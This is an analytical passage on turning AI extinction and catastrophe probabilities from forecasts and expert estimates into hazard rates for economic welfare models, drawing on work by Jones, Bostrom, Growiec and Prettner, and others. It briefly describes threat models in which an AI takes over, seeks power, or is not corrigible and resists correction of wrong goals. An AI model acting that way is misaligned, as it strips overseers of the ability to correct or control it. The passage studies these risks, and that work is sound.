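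The same tournament asked about AI. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports median forecasts for extinction and for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction includes a fall in the population to below 5,000. For extinction, the superforecasters gave 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, while the AI experts gave 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. For the broader catastrophe, the superforecasters gave 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13% by the same years, and the AI experts gave 0.35%, 5% and 12%. Counting from the end of 2022, these medians imply the following hazards per year.

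| Forecasters and event | 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 | Single rate to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% | 0.0049% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% | 0.039% |
| Superforecasters, over 10% killed | 0.0013% | 0.036% | 0.028% | 0.028% |
| AI experts, over 10% killed | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% | 0.16% |

The groups disagree about the timing as well as the amount of risk. The extinction hazard implied by the experts' forecasts is highest between 2030 and 2050, while the one implied by the superforecasters' is nearly five times as high after 2050 as in those two decades. Yet the superforecasters' hazard for the broader catastrophe falls slightly after 2050, so they seem to expect AI catastrophes to become more lethal later in the century but not more frequent.

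Using a single rate for the whole period moves some of the risk to earlier years, where discounting reduces it less. Suppose wellbeing is constant, ρ is 3% and the hazard ends in 2100. The superforecasters' single rate lowers the value of the future by 0.15%, but their three separate rates lower it by 0.10%, so the single rate overstates the loss by half. For the experts, the two methods give losses of 1.16% and 1.08%, which are close enough for most purposes.

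These hazards are rougher than the probabilities behind them. Each median comes from a separate question, and the median forecaster for 2030 may not be the median forecaster for 2050, so a row of the table need not describe any one person's beliefs. Subtracting two uncertain numbers also magnifies their errors. The method only makes sense when the estimates for all dates come from the same source. Combining Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 with the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 would give a negative hazard, which is impossible.

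A model that starts in 2027 should skip the years of the first interval that have already passed. This assumes the forecasters would still give the same rates for the years ahead, but Hadshar notes that they stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022.

### Two older figures and what they meant

The Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, contains perhaps the best-known extinction hazard in economics. Stern argued that we should care less about future generations only to the extent that they might never exist, and not out of impatience. The Review therefore set the pure discount rate at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that a meteorite, nuclear war or similar disaster would end humanity.

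Stern's rate of 0.1% a year compounds to a 9.5% chance of extinction over a century, which looks high for the kinds of disaster Stern had in mind. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 1% for extinction from all causes by 2100, or about 0.013% a year, roughly an eighth of Stern's rate. But Stern chose 0.1% as a small, defensible discount rate, not as a forecast. It also had nothing to do with AI, so it doesn't support Ord's estimate, which happens to imply a similar rate of 0.105% a year.

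Ord did mean to estimate the risk from AI, but Hadshar points out that his 10% in *The Precipice* (2020) runs to 2120 and covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Growiec and Prettner's date of 2100 shortens the period from 100 years to 80, which raises the hazard from 0.105% to 0.132% a year. Ord also says that his estimates show only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low. Over the full 100 years, that gives a range from 0.034% to 0.36% a year.

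Ord also did not intend the figure as a permanent rate. *Critical review of The Precipice* explains that Ord considers the present century unusually dangerous and the current level of risk "unsustainable". Whether the hazard is permanent matters a great deal when the discount rate is as low as Stern's. Suppose wellbeing is constant, ρ is 0.1%, and Ord's AI hazard is added to ρ. The hazard then reduces the value of the future by 51% if it continues forever, but by 9.5% if it ends in 2120.

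## Risk that depends on whether and when advanced AI arrives

Two people may both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, one because they believe advanced AI is fairly safe and the other because they believe it is extremely dangerous but unlikely to be built. The conversions so far give both people the same hazard rate. A planner who already has the AI and must decide whether to use it needs to distinguish between these beliefs, because the AI's existence is no longer uncertain.

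### Separating arrival from danger

If AI can cause the catastrophe only once transformative AI has arrived, then

P(doom) = P(arrival) × P(doom given arrival)

The last term is the conditional risk, which a modeller can calculate by dividing the stated probability of catastrophe by the probability of arrival in the same period. A p(doom) of 5% implies a conditional risk of 5% if arrival is certain, 10% if the probability of arrival is 50%, and 25% if it is 20%.

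Jones's planner chooses between using AI and doing without it, so δ in that model is a conditional risk. Jones's later paper on safety spending also assumes that AI will be developed. The unconditional risk suits other questions, such as how much the risk of extinction should add to the discount rate today, when nobody knows whether advanced AI will arrive.

Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 can be split this way using Carlsmith's own numbers, which Hadshar lists. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, and then an 80% chance of strong incentives to deploy them. Carlsmith then gave a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and a 65% chance that some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. These four probabilities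 multiply to about 14%, and later steps reduce this to 5%. Dividing 5% by the first probability gives a risk of 7.7% once such systems are feasible. Dividing by the first two gives 9.6% once people also have strong incentives to deploy them, which is closer to the situation of Jones's planner.

The short formula leaves out catastrophes that AI causes without the arrival event. The full version is

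P(doom) = P(arrival) × P(doom given arrival) + P(no arrival) × P(doom given no arrival)

The extra term, which covers catastrophe when AI has not arrived by the deadline, matters when that deadline is earlier than the one for the catastrophe. After the 2022 forecasting tournament known as the XPT, the organisers asked participants about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. If AGI did arrive by then, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%. The product is 0.13%, but the same group's unconditional estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. The difference must come from futures in which AGI arrives after 2070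 or not at all.

Dividing 0.225% by 13% would therefore give a conditional risk of 1.7%, well above the 1% the superforecasters stated. For the AI experts, the same division gives 10%, compared with a stated 6%. The comparison is rough because the follow-up survey offered no incentives for accuracy and its conditional question covered human extinction from any cause. Still, a conditional risk that forecasters state directly is usually a better input than one obtained by division.

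### Spreading the risk over possible arrival dates

Suppose that AI brings a one-off risk δ at the moment it arrives. Let f(t) be the chance that it arrives in year t, and F(t) the chance that it has arrived by the end of that year. Seen from today,

chance of catastrophe in year t = δ · f(t)

cumulative probability by year t = δ · F(t)

If advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving, spread evenly over ten years, the chance of arrival is 5% a year. If δ, the chance that its arrival leads to catastrophe, is 10%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% a year and 5% over the decade.

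To turn these yearly chances into hazard rates, divide by the survival probability at the start of the year:

h(t) = δ · f(t) / [1 − δ · F(t − 1)]

In the example, this rises from 0.50% in the first year to 0.52% in the tenth, a difference small enough to ignore in most models. With δ at 90%, it would rise from 4.5% to 7.6%.

A planner who can change course later needs a rate that depends on whether the AI has arrived, which everyone will know by the tenth year. If it has arrived and people survived, this risk is zero. If it has not, the chance that it arrives in the tenth year is 5% out of the remaining 55%, or 9.1%, and the risk for that year is 0.91%. The 0.52% is an average over these two cases. It is right for a plan fixed at the start, but too low for a planner in year ten if the AI has not yet arrived.

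*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) provides a real distribution of arrival dates, from a panel surveyed in April and May. To count as AGI in the survey, AI must outperform strong professionals at most non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, a majority of the panel will agree that such AI exists. Conditional on this, the experts give a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. AGI therefore has a 20% chance (a quarter of the 80%) of arriving in each of three periods: up to 2039, from 2039 to 2050, and from 2050 to 2065. Assuming δ is 10%, the yearly risks are as follows.

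| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival per year | Chance of catastrophe per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 20% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 2039–2050 | 20% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 2050–2065 | 20% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| 2065–2100 | 20% | 0.6% | 0.06% |

The cumulative risk reaches 8% by 2100. The hazard rate falls late in the century only because the experts expect advanced AI to have arrived by then.

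All this assumes that the danger ends soon after arrival, which the tournament's superforecasters do not seem to believe. Given AGI by 2070, they put the risk of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so two-thirds of that risk comes after 2100. The AI experts put it at 6% by 2100 and only 7% by 2200. A single δ at arrival therefore fits the experts' view reasonably well but is a poor summary of the superforecasters'.

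### Growiec and Prettner's four steps

Growiec and Prettner divide the path to catastrophe more finely, in the April 2026 version of their paper. Their first probability, p₁, is that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period. Next, p₂ is the chance that it takes over, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. Then p₃ is the chance that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing from the start. If they are aligned, p₄ is the chance that the AI is not corrigible, so that nobody can correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, which gives

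p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Dividing the total risk by p₁ gives the risk once transformative AI has arrived, and dividing it by p₁p₂ gives the risk once that AI has taken over, which is p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄. The formula leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which Growiec and Prettner say would add to the total.

They then choose values that reproduce well-known public estimates. The table shows seven of their nine scenarios, with the two conditional risks added. Besides people already mentioned, it includes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of two AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

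| Public estimate to match | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Risk given arrival | Risk given takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, above 95% | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Hinton, 50% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 68% | 76% |
| Bengio, 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 38% | 75% |
| Amodei, 10–25% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 65% |
| Musk, 10–20% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 15% | 19% |
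| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | 1.9% | 19% |
| LeCun, below 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 2% |

Growiec and Prettner chose the values of p₁ to p₄ as illustrations. They know of no expert who has estimated these four steps, and they warn readers not to attribute the numbers to the people whose totals they match.

The totals for Musk and the superforecasters differ by a factor of 40, yet the risk after a takeover is 19% in both rows. The chance of arrival accounts for a factor of five and the chance of takeover for a factor of eight. If these were the superforecasters' real views, they would disagree with Musk about whether AI will ever be in charge, but not about how dangerous it would be if it were. However, many other combinations also produce the superforecasters' total of 0.38%. If p₁ and p₂ were 1 and the risk after takeover were 0.38%,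 the total would be the same, but the disagreement would be entirely about alignment.

The choice of combination matters because the models start at different steps. In Growiec and Prettner's welfare calculations, time zero is the moment of takeover, so the comparable number in the superforecasters' row is 19%, fifty times the headline figure. A planner deciding whether to build transformative AI would use 1.9%, but should not combine it with explosive growth. Growiec and Prettner argue that human decisions would hold the economy back unless the AI takes over, and in this row a takeover follows only one arrival in ten, while the other nine bring a more modest acceleration.

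If the answer at every step is 50%, the result depends on how many steps there are, so that answer is not neutral. The four steps above give 19%. Merging arrival and takeover into a single event with a 50% chance would double that to 38%.

### What forecasters say about arrival

Growiec and Prettner's p₁ of 20% for the superforecasters can be checked against superforecasters' own forecasts of arrival, which vary widely with the event used to define it. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median was 74.8% that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, but only 2.75% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by then. Combining each forecast with the same 0.38% probability of extinction gives a different conditional risk.

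| Arrival event, by 2100 | Probability | Implied conditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 74.8% | 0.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner's assumed arrival | 20% | 1.9% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year | 2.75% | 14% |

Jones's break-even of 4.9% lies between the last two rows. The last event is the most natural choice for a growth model, since fast growth is what the planner gets in return for the risk. But the 14% is fragile because it comes from dividing one small median by another and assumes that AI could cause extinction only in a world with such growth. When the organisers asked directly about extinction by 2100, given such growth by 2070, the superforecasters said 1%.

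Their arrival forecasts also contradict each other. In the follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. A single person could not consistently give both answers, because the longer period includes the shorter one. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 at least as likely as not, while about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Indirect methods give much higher numbers. *xpt forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that a model by Epoch AI, a research group, gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 66% by 2100 when researchers used superforecasters' forecasts as inputs. Part of the gap between 53% and 3.8% comes from the definition of transformative AI, and the model's structure adds assumptions that the superforecasters may not share.

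Researchers' estimates are just as sensitive to how advanced AI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would arrive by 2047. Asking instead when labour would be automated moved the median by more than 69 years. A modeller should therefore take the probabilities of arrival and catastrophe from questions about the same kind of AI.

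### Shorter timelines in 2026

Arrival forecasts have moved quickly since these surveys. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates software engineering had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026), all of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

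Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI. Under the AI Futures Project's own model, last updated less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%.

Other forecasters have changed their estimates less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline. In the spring, before METR's estimate appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date near 2050.

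An older p(doom) includes an older view of arrival. If the conditional risk has not changed, a modeller can update the total by replacing the chance of arrival:

new P(doom) = old P(doom) × new P(arrival) / old P(arrival)

Raising Carlsmith's 65% to 95% would increase his 5% risk by 2070 to 7.3%. Estimates that run to 2100 often can't rise much this way because they already treat AGI as likely. The tournament's AI experts put the chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100 at 87%, so raising that to 100% would increase their 3% extinction risk only to about 3.4%.

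Estimates for the next few years can change far more, and the simple rule becomes unreliable for them. The same experts gave a 9% chance of the AGI event by 2030 and a 0.02% chance of extinction by then, a ratio of 0.2%, compared with 3.4% for 2100. They may have expected a delay between arrival and catastrophe, or thought the first such systems would be less dangerous than later ones. If the chance of arrival by 2030 is now 50%, the 2030 ratio implies a 0.11% risk of extinction by then, while the 2100 ratio implies 1.7%, assuming no delay. Only five of the AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, so neither number deserves much trust, but the fifteenfold gap shows how much the estimated risk depends on the delay.

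Earlier arrival also makes a given total risk worse for a planner who discounts the future. Suppose wellbeing is constant, ρ is 3% and the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10%. If the modeller spreads that risk at a constant rate from the end of 2026 to 2100, it lowers the value of the future by 4.1%. If the risk all falls twenty years from now, the loss is 5.5%. If it all falls next year, the loss is 9.7%. During 2026, a person could switch from placing all the risk twenty years away to placing it all in the next year without changing their estimate of "10% by 2100".

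None of this changes δ for a planner who decides at the moment of arrival, unless an early arrival is more dangerous. Growiec and Prettner list short timelines among the reasons alignment is hard, since researchers have less time to solve it. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Anyone who accepts this should raise the conditional risk whenever they raise the chance of arrival, and the updating rule above then underestimates the total risk.

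### What the estimate assumes about safety efforts

People who estimate the risk also have to guess how companies and governments will respond to it. In Hadshar's summary of the tournament debates, forecasters who argued for a low risk said that the field of AI safety is growing, that AI may help with safety research and that regulation will work. Some also expected deliberate slowdowns to delay AI. Other forecasters doubted that regulation would reduce the risk. The medians therefore combine views about the technology with views about policy, and nobody recorded how much each contributed.

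Jones's spending model requires a starting risk without any such response. It defines δ₀ as the probability of extinction if nobody spends anything on mitigation. If people spend a share s of GDP for T years, Jones's formula can be written as

δ = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)]

where φ is the fraction of the risk that spending can remove, and ξ is how much of that fraction a full year's GDP would eliminate. The baseline values are 0.5 for both, with T at ten years. Suppose a survey respondent answers 5% while expecting the world to spend 1% of GDP a year on safety. The formula then gives a δ₀ of 5.2%. If the respondent expects 15.8% of GDP, the optimal share at Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 7.5%.

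The correction is much larger if policy works as well as the AI Futures Project imagines. In its worked example, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed drops to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Cumulative hazard falls by 63%, from 1.386 to 0.511. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the same 63% cut in hazard to a less pessimistic starting probability of 25% and gets 10%. Scaling the probabilities instead of the hazards would have given 13%.

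If the respondent was counting on such a regime, reversing the calculation turns their 5% into 13%. The same survey answer could therefore stand for a starting risk of 5.2% or 13%, depending on what the respondent expected and how well it would work. Jones assumed the effectiveness of spending, and the 75% and 40% are judgements, so neither correction rests on measurement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also concedes that the regime would take longer to prepare than its alternatives and may be hard to run competently.

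If an estimate already allows for safety work, a modeller who uses it as δ₀ and then subtracts the effect of safety spending counts the benefit twice. The same estimate may be right for a planner who is only deciding whether to use the AI, as long as the expected safety work happens.

Some recent estimates are explicitly conditional on policy. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly estimates a 70% risk of human extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). To calculate an overall probability, a modeller also needs the chance that either measure is adopted and the risk that would remain if it were. For example, if that chance is 50% and the remaining risk is 20%, the overall risk is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%.

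In Gan's version of the full-speed scenario, the AI company faces no regulation but spends 5% of its computing power on safety research. If that research reduces the risk, the 75% is lower than a true δ₀, which assumes no safety effort.

The survey that Kestin and Soares ran at Harvard in March 2026 has the same ambiguity. They added an instruction that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out strict regulation but leaves respondents free to assume that the companies manage safety themselves.

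About 180 people attended the event, which consisted of a 13-minute talk by Soares, a moderated conversation of about 35 minutes in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Attendees answered anonymously before and after, choosing among seven ranges from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it.

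We cannot tell how much of the gap between the researchers' mean of 16.2% in 2023 and the audience's 50.5% comes from the added instruction to assume no government intervention, because nobody at Harvard answered the question without it. Kestin and Soares mention other differences that could also have contributed. The audience was self-selected, more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, and the researchers could type any number, while the audience picked a range.

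The change during the evening is easier to interpret because the wording stayed the same. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% moved up. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the anonymous format would have reduced it.

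To measure how the word "unimpeded" changes estimates, a survey would have to randomly assign its respondents to the two wordings, as Grace and colleagues did with their versions of the question. A third wording could specify no safety effort of any kind, the condition Jones's δ₀ requires.

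## One-off, constant or changing risk in published models

Once a modeller has settled which event a probability refers to, over what period and on what condition, they must still decide where it enters the model. Published models differ on this, and few use a value from a survey or forecast.

| Model | How the risk enters | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, first model of 2023 | Constant hazard while the AI runs | 1% or 2% a year | Invented for illustration |
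| Jones, second model of 2023 | One-off risk at adoption | None | Jones solves for the break-even risk |
| Jones, 2025 | One-off risk after 5 to 20 years | 1%, varied from 0% to 2% | Jones's choice, below the survey medians he cites |
| Bostrom | One-off risk at launch, lower after a delay | 1% to 99% | A grid of possible values |
| Growiec and Prettner | Hazard that rises with consumption | None | They solve for the highest acceptable risk |
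| Gan | Hazard that depends on capability, speed and safety research | 75% over 18 months | A judgement by the AI Futures Project |

### A constant hazard while the AI runs

In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones lets a planner choose how many years, T, to run the AI. Running it raises consumption per person from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−hT). To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. Expected welfare per person is

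e^(−hT) · u(c₀e^(gT))/ρ

Let v be the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, which is about 6 for Americans today. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

h · v < g

The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the extra growth. If the AI brings growth of 10% a year, the planner starts it only if h is below 10%/6, or 1.67% a year. Jones's two invented values, 1% and 2%, fall on either side of this limit, so doubling the risk cuts the optimal running time to zero. The limit is the same for every level of risk aversion because Jones sets v to 6 at today's consumption in each case. Risk aversion affects only how fast v rises as people get richer, and therefore how soon the planner switches the AI off.

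Replacing the invented values requires a risk per year of use rather than per calendar year. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years of use, h is 1.05% a year and the planner starts the AI. If the same 10% covers five years of use, h is 2.1% a year and the planner leaves it off. The discount rate ρ doesn't affect this choice because all the growth and danger come at once, so ρ scales the value of every option equally.

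### A single risk, now or later

Jones's second model replaces the running time with a yes-or-no decision. Welfare depends on the growth rate g and the yearly death rate m:

U(g, m) = ū/(ρ − b + m) + [c₀^(1−γ)/(1−γ)]/[ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g]

Here b is the birth rate, which enters because the planner counts everyone who will be born. The planner adopts the AI if (1 − δ) times welfare with it exceeds welfare without it, so the break-even risk is

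δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

Jones sets ρ − b and m at 1% each, and growth at 2% without AI and 10% with it. At γ = 2, ū is 7. Welfare is then 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7 with it, which gives the break-even of 4.9% used earlier. Jones points out that this approach avoids choosing a value for the risk, but readers then need an estimate of δ to compare with the 4.9%.

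In the 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones moves the one-off risk to the end of a period of T years. A person maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

where x is spending on safety, V is the value of life after the period, and β = 0.99^T discounts it. The baseline T is ten years. People enjoy those ten years whatever happens, so less is at stake than if the risk came today. Jones values the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at about 180 times yearly consumption. Ten years later the person has thirty years left instead of forty, and with discounting the figure falls to about 120.

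Jones's baseline risk of 1%, like the rest of his range from 0% to 2%, is below both of the survey medians he cites. He describes the 1% both as a benchmark for the next two decades and as a risk over the next decade or so. In his simulations, he varies the period T between 5 and 20 years without a matching change in the risk, so a 1% risk can represent a hazard of 0.20% or 0.05% a year. A modeller who starts from a hazard rate should let the one-off risk grow with the period. At 0.1% a year, it would be 0.5% over five years and 2% over twenty.

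Growiec and Prettner object that a one-off risk leaves out catastrophes that come later. For example, an AI with good initial goals might resist correction when those goals turn out to be wrong. In one of their scenarios, extinction happens at a known date T. The survival term is 1 until that date and 0 afterwards, so the planner weighs a fixed number of rich years against an endless future of ordinary growth.

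### Launch risk that falls while people wait

A delay can also make the launch safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction, a, of the remaining risk each year. If launching today would carry a risk of p₀, launching after t years carries

δ(t) = p₀e^(−rt), with r = −ln(1 − a)

The formula for r is the one that turns a yearly probability into a hazard rate, here applied to a shrinking risk. In the meantime, people die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40. After a successful launch, the rate falls to m₁, or 1/1,400. The expected number of years left to a person is

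E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time:

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If t* is negative, the best time to launch is now. Substituting t* into the formula for the launch risk gives (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which does not contain p₀. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, people should launch once the risk has fallen to 18.6%. That takes 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50% and eight months from 20%. The initial estimate therefore affects how long to wait, but it affects the risk accepted at launch only if it is already below 18.6%.

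Bostrom tries seven values of p₀, from 1% to 99%. In a later version of the model, nobody knows the true risk and each of the seven values is equally likely. Their average is 50%, ten times the lower of the survey medians, but this results from which values Bostrom picked. The pace of safety work also varies in that version. Progress is moderate until AGI exists, very fast for some weeks or months while researchers study the finished system, and slower after that.

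Like Jones's δ₀, p₀ leaves out future safety work, so a modeller has to adjust a survey answer before using it. Suppose a respondent expects AGI in ten years, gives a 10% chance that it will cause a catastrophe, and expects safety work to remove 10% of the remaining risk each year. The matching p₀ is then 10%/0.9^10, or about 29%. Entering 10% would count the ten years of safety work twice.

### Hazards that change with wealth and technology

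Other models tie the hazard to the state of the economy. The first version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020, has a hazard that rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. Growiec and Prettner write it as

h(t) = k · C(t)^ε · B(t)^(−β)

where C is consumption, B is the stock of goods that provide safety, and k sets the overall level of risk. The exponents ε and β set how strongly consumption and safety goods affect the hazard. In the later version, people consume a share x of output and give up the rest to reduce risk:

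h(t) = k · C(t)^ε · x(t)^β

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they devote a growing share of output to safety. The hazard first rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the inverted U that Simon Kuznets proposed for inequality during development. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the share of output people consume falls towards zero fast enough. Consumption can still grow, provided output grows faster than that share shrinks.

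Growiec and Prettner doubt that this would happen after an AI takeover. An AI whose goals were fixed before anyone noticed the danger might spend nothing on safety. For that case they use two simpler hazards:

h(t) = ε · ln C(t)

h(t) = h̄ · (1 − e^(−ζ(C(t) − 1)))

Here C is a multiple of the minimum people need to survive. If consumption starts at that minimum and grows at rate g, the first hazard rises in a straight line, and humanity's expected survival time is √(π/(2εg)) years. With ε at 0.001, that is 177 years at 5% annual growth and 72 years at 30%. Faster growth shortens survival because nothing offsets the added danger from higher consumption.

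The second hazard levels off at h̄. Growiec and Prettner set ζ to 0.00005, so the hazard reaches half its limit when consumption is about 14,000 times the minimum. Consumption growing at 30% a year from the minimum would reach that level in 32 years. In practice this form describes a few decades of very low risk followed by a nearly constant hazard. Growiec and Prettner solve for the values of ε or h̄ at which the planner is indifferent between having transformative AI and not having it, rather than estimating them from evidence.

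A forecast could supply ε. When the hazard rises in a straight line, the cumulative hazard after T years is εgT²/2, so

ε = −2 · ln(1 − P)/(gT²)

A 10% probability of extinction over a century, with growth of 30% a year, gives an ε of 0.00007. But this form also implies that those who survive the first century face a 27% chance of extinction in the second.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a more favourable view of growth by asking how long society spends at each level of technology. If the hazard depends only on that level, A, the cumulative hazard is

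H = ∫ h(A)/A′ dA

where A′ is the speed of progress. Moving twice as fast halves the time at every level and so halves H. A 30% chance of catastrophe along the way would fall to 16%. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* tested this kind of model with two extreme cases. If growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard in the model would stay constant, but the commenter expected it to drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. If society jumped instantly to the end of growth, the model would imply almost no risk, which the commenter also found hard to believe. The first objection depends on where the danger comes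 from, since existing nuclear weapons would remain a threat without new research. The second objection is stronger because a model in which only time spent at a technology level is dangerous cannot include the danger of inventing new technologies.

### From 75% to a monthly hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished between state risk and step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes state risk as the risk that accumulates over time from being in a vulnerable condition, such as exposure to asteroids. Step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of superintelligence, and does not accumulate while people wait.

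Gan uses both in a model of the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 over this period, and time is in months. The hazard is

h(t) = [a(F) + b(F) · F′(t)] · e^(−K(t))

The first term is the danger of operating a model with capability F for a month. The second is the danger of advancing at speed F′. K is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding ln 2 to it halves both dangers.

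To calibrate this equation, Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months at full speed.

1. **Convert the probability.** As calculated earlier, 75% is a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39.
2. **Spread it over capability levels.** Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range and that the hazard per unit of capability grows exponentially, as D · e^(κF). The upper half then has e^(κ/2) times as much hazard as the lower half. Setting this ratio to 3 gives κ = 2 ln 3, or 2.2. The total, D(e^κ − 1)/κ, must equal 1.39, so D is 0.38.
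3. **Place it on the calendar.** Computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, so capability reaches the halfway point only after 15.1 months. The remaining three months contain three quarters of the danger. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end. A rate can exceed 1, and a full month at 1.20 would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe.
4. **Divide it between the two dangers.** Gan assigns half the hazard to operating the models and half to advancing them.
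5. **Work out how much safety research helps.** Under a regime of outside risk assessment, the AI Futures Project's probability is about 40%, a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Gan represents this regime as a twelve-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues. The pause itself adds 0.018, so the knowledge gained must cut the original 1.39 to 0.49. That requires a month of safety research to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.
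6. **Remove the protection.** A company at full speed also learns about safety, and by month 18 this has cut the hazard by a factor of 4.7. Without any safety knowledge, the final hazard would be about 5.6 a month.

Only the 75%, the 18 months and the 40% in these steps come from the AI Futures Project, and they are judgements too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses the same model and lists the even split and the share of late hazard as assumptions in a table.

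How much of the hazard comes late matters a great deal. Gan's path and a constant hazard at the same average, 7.7% a month, both give a 75% risk of catastrophe by month 18. But if the company stops after 15.1 months and the danger ends there, the risk is 29% on Gan's path and 69% with the constant hazard.

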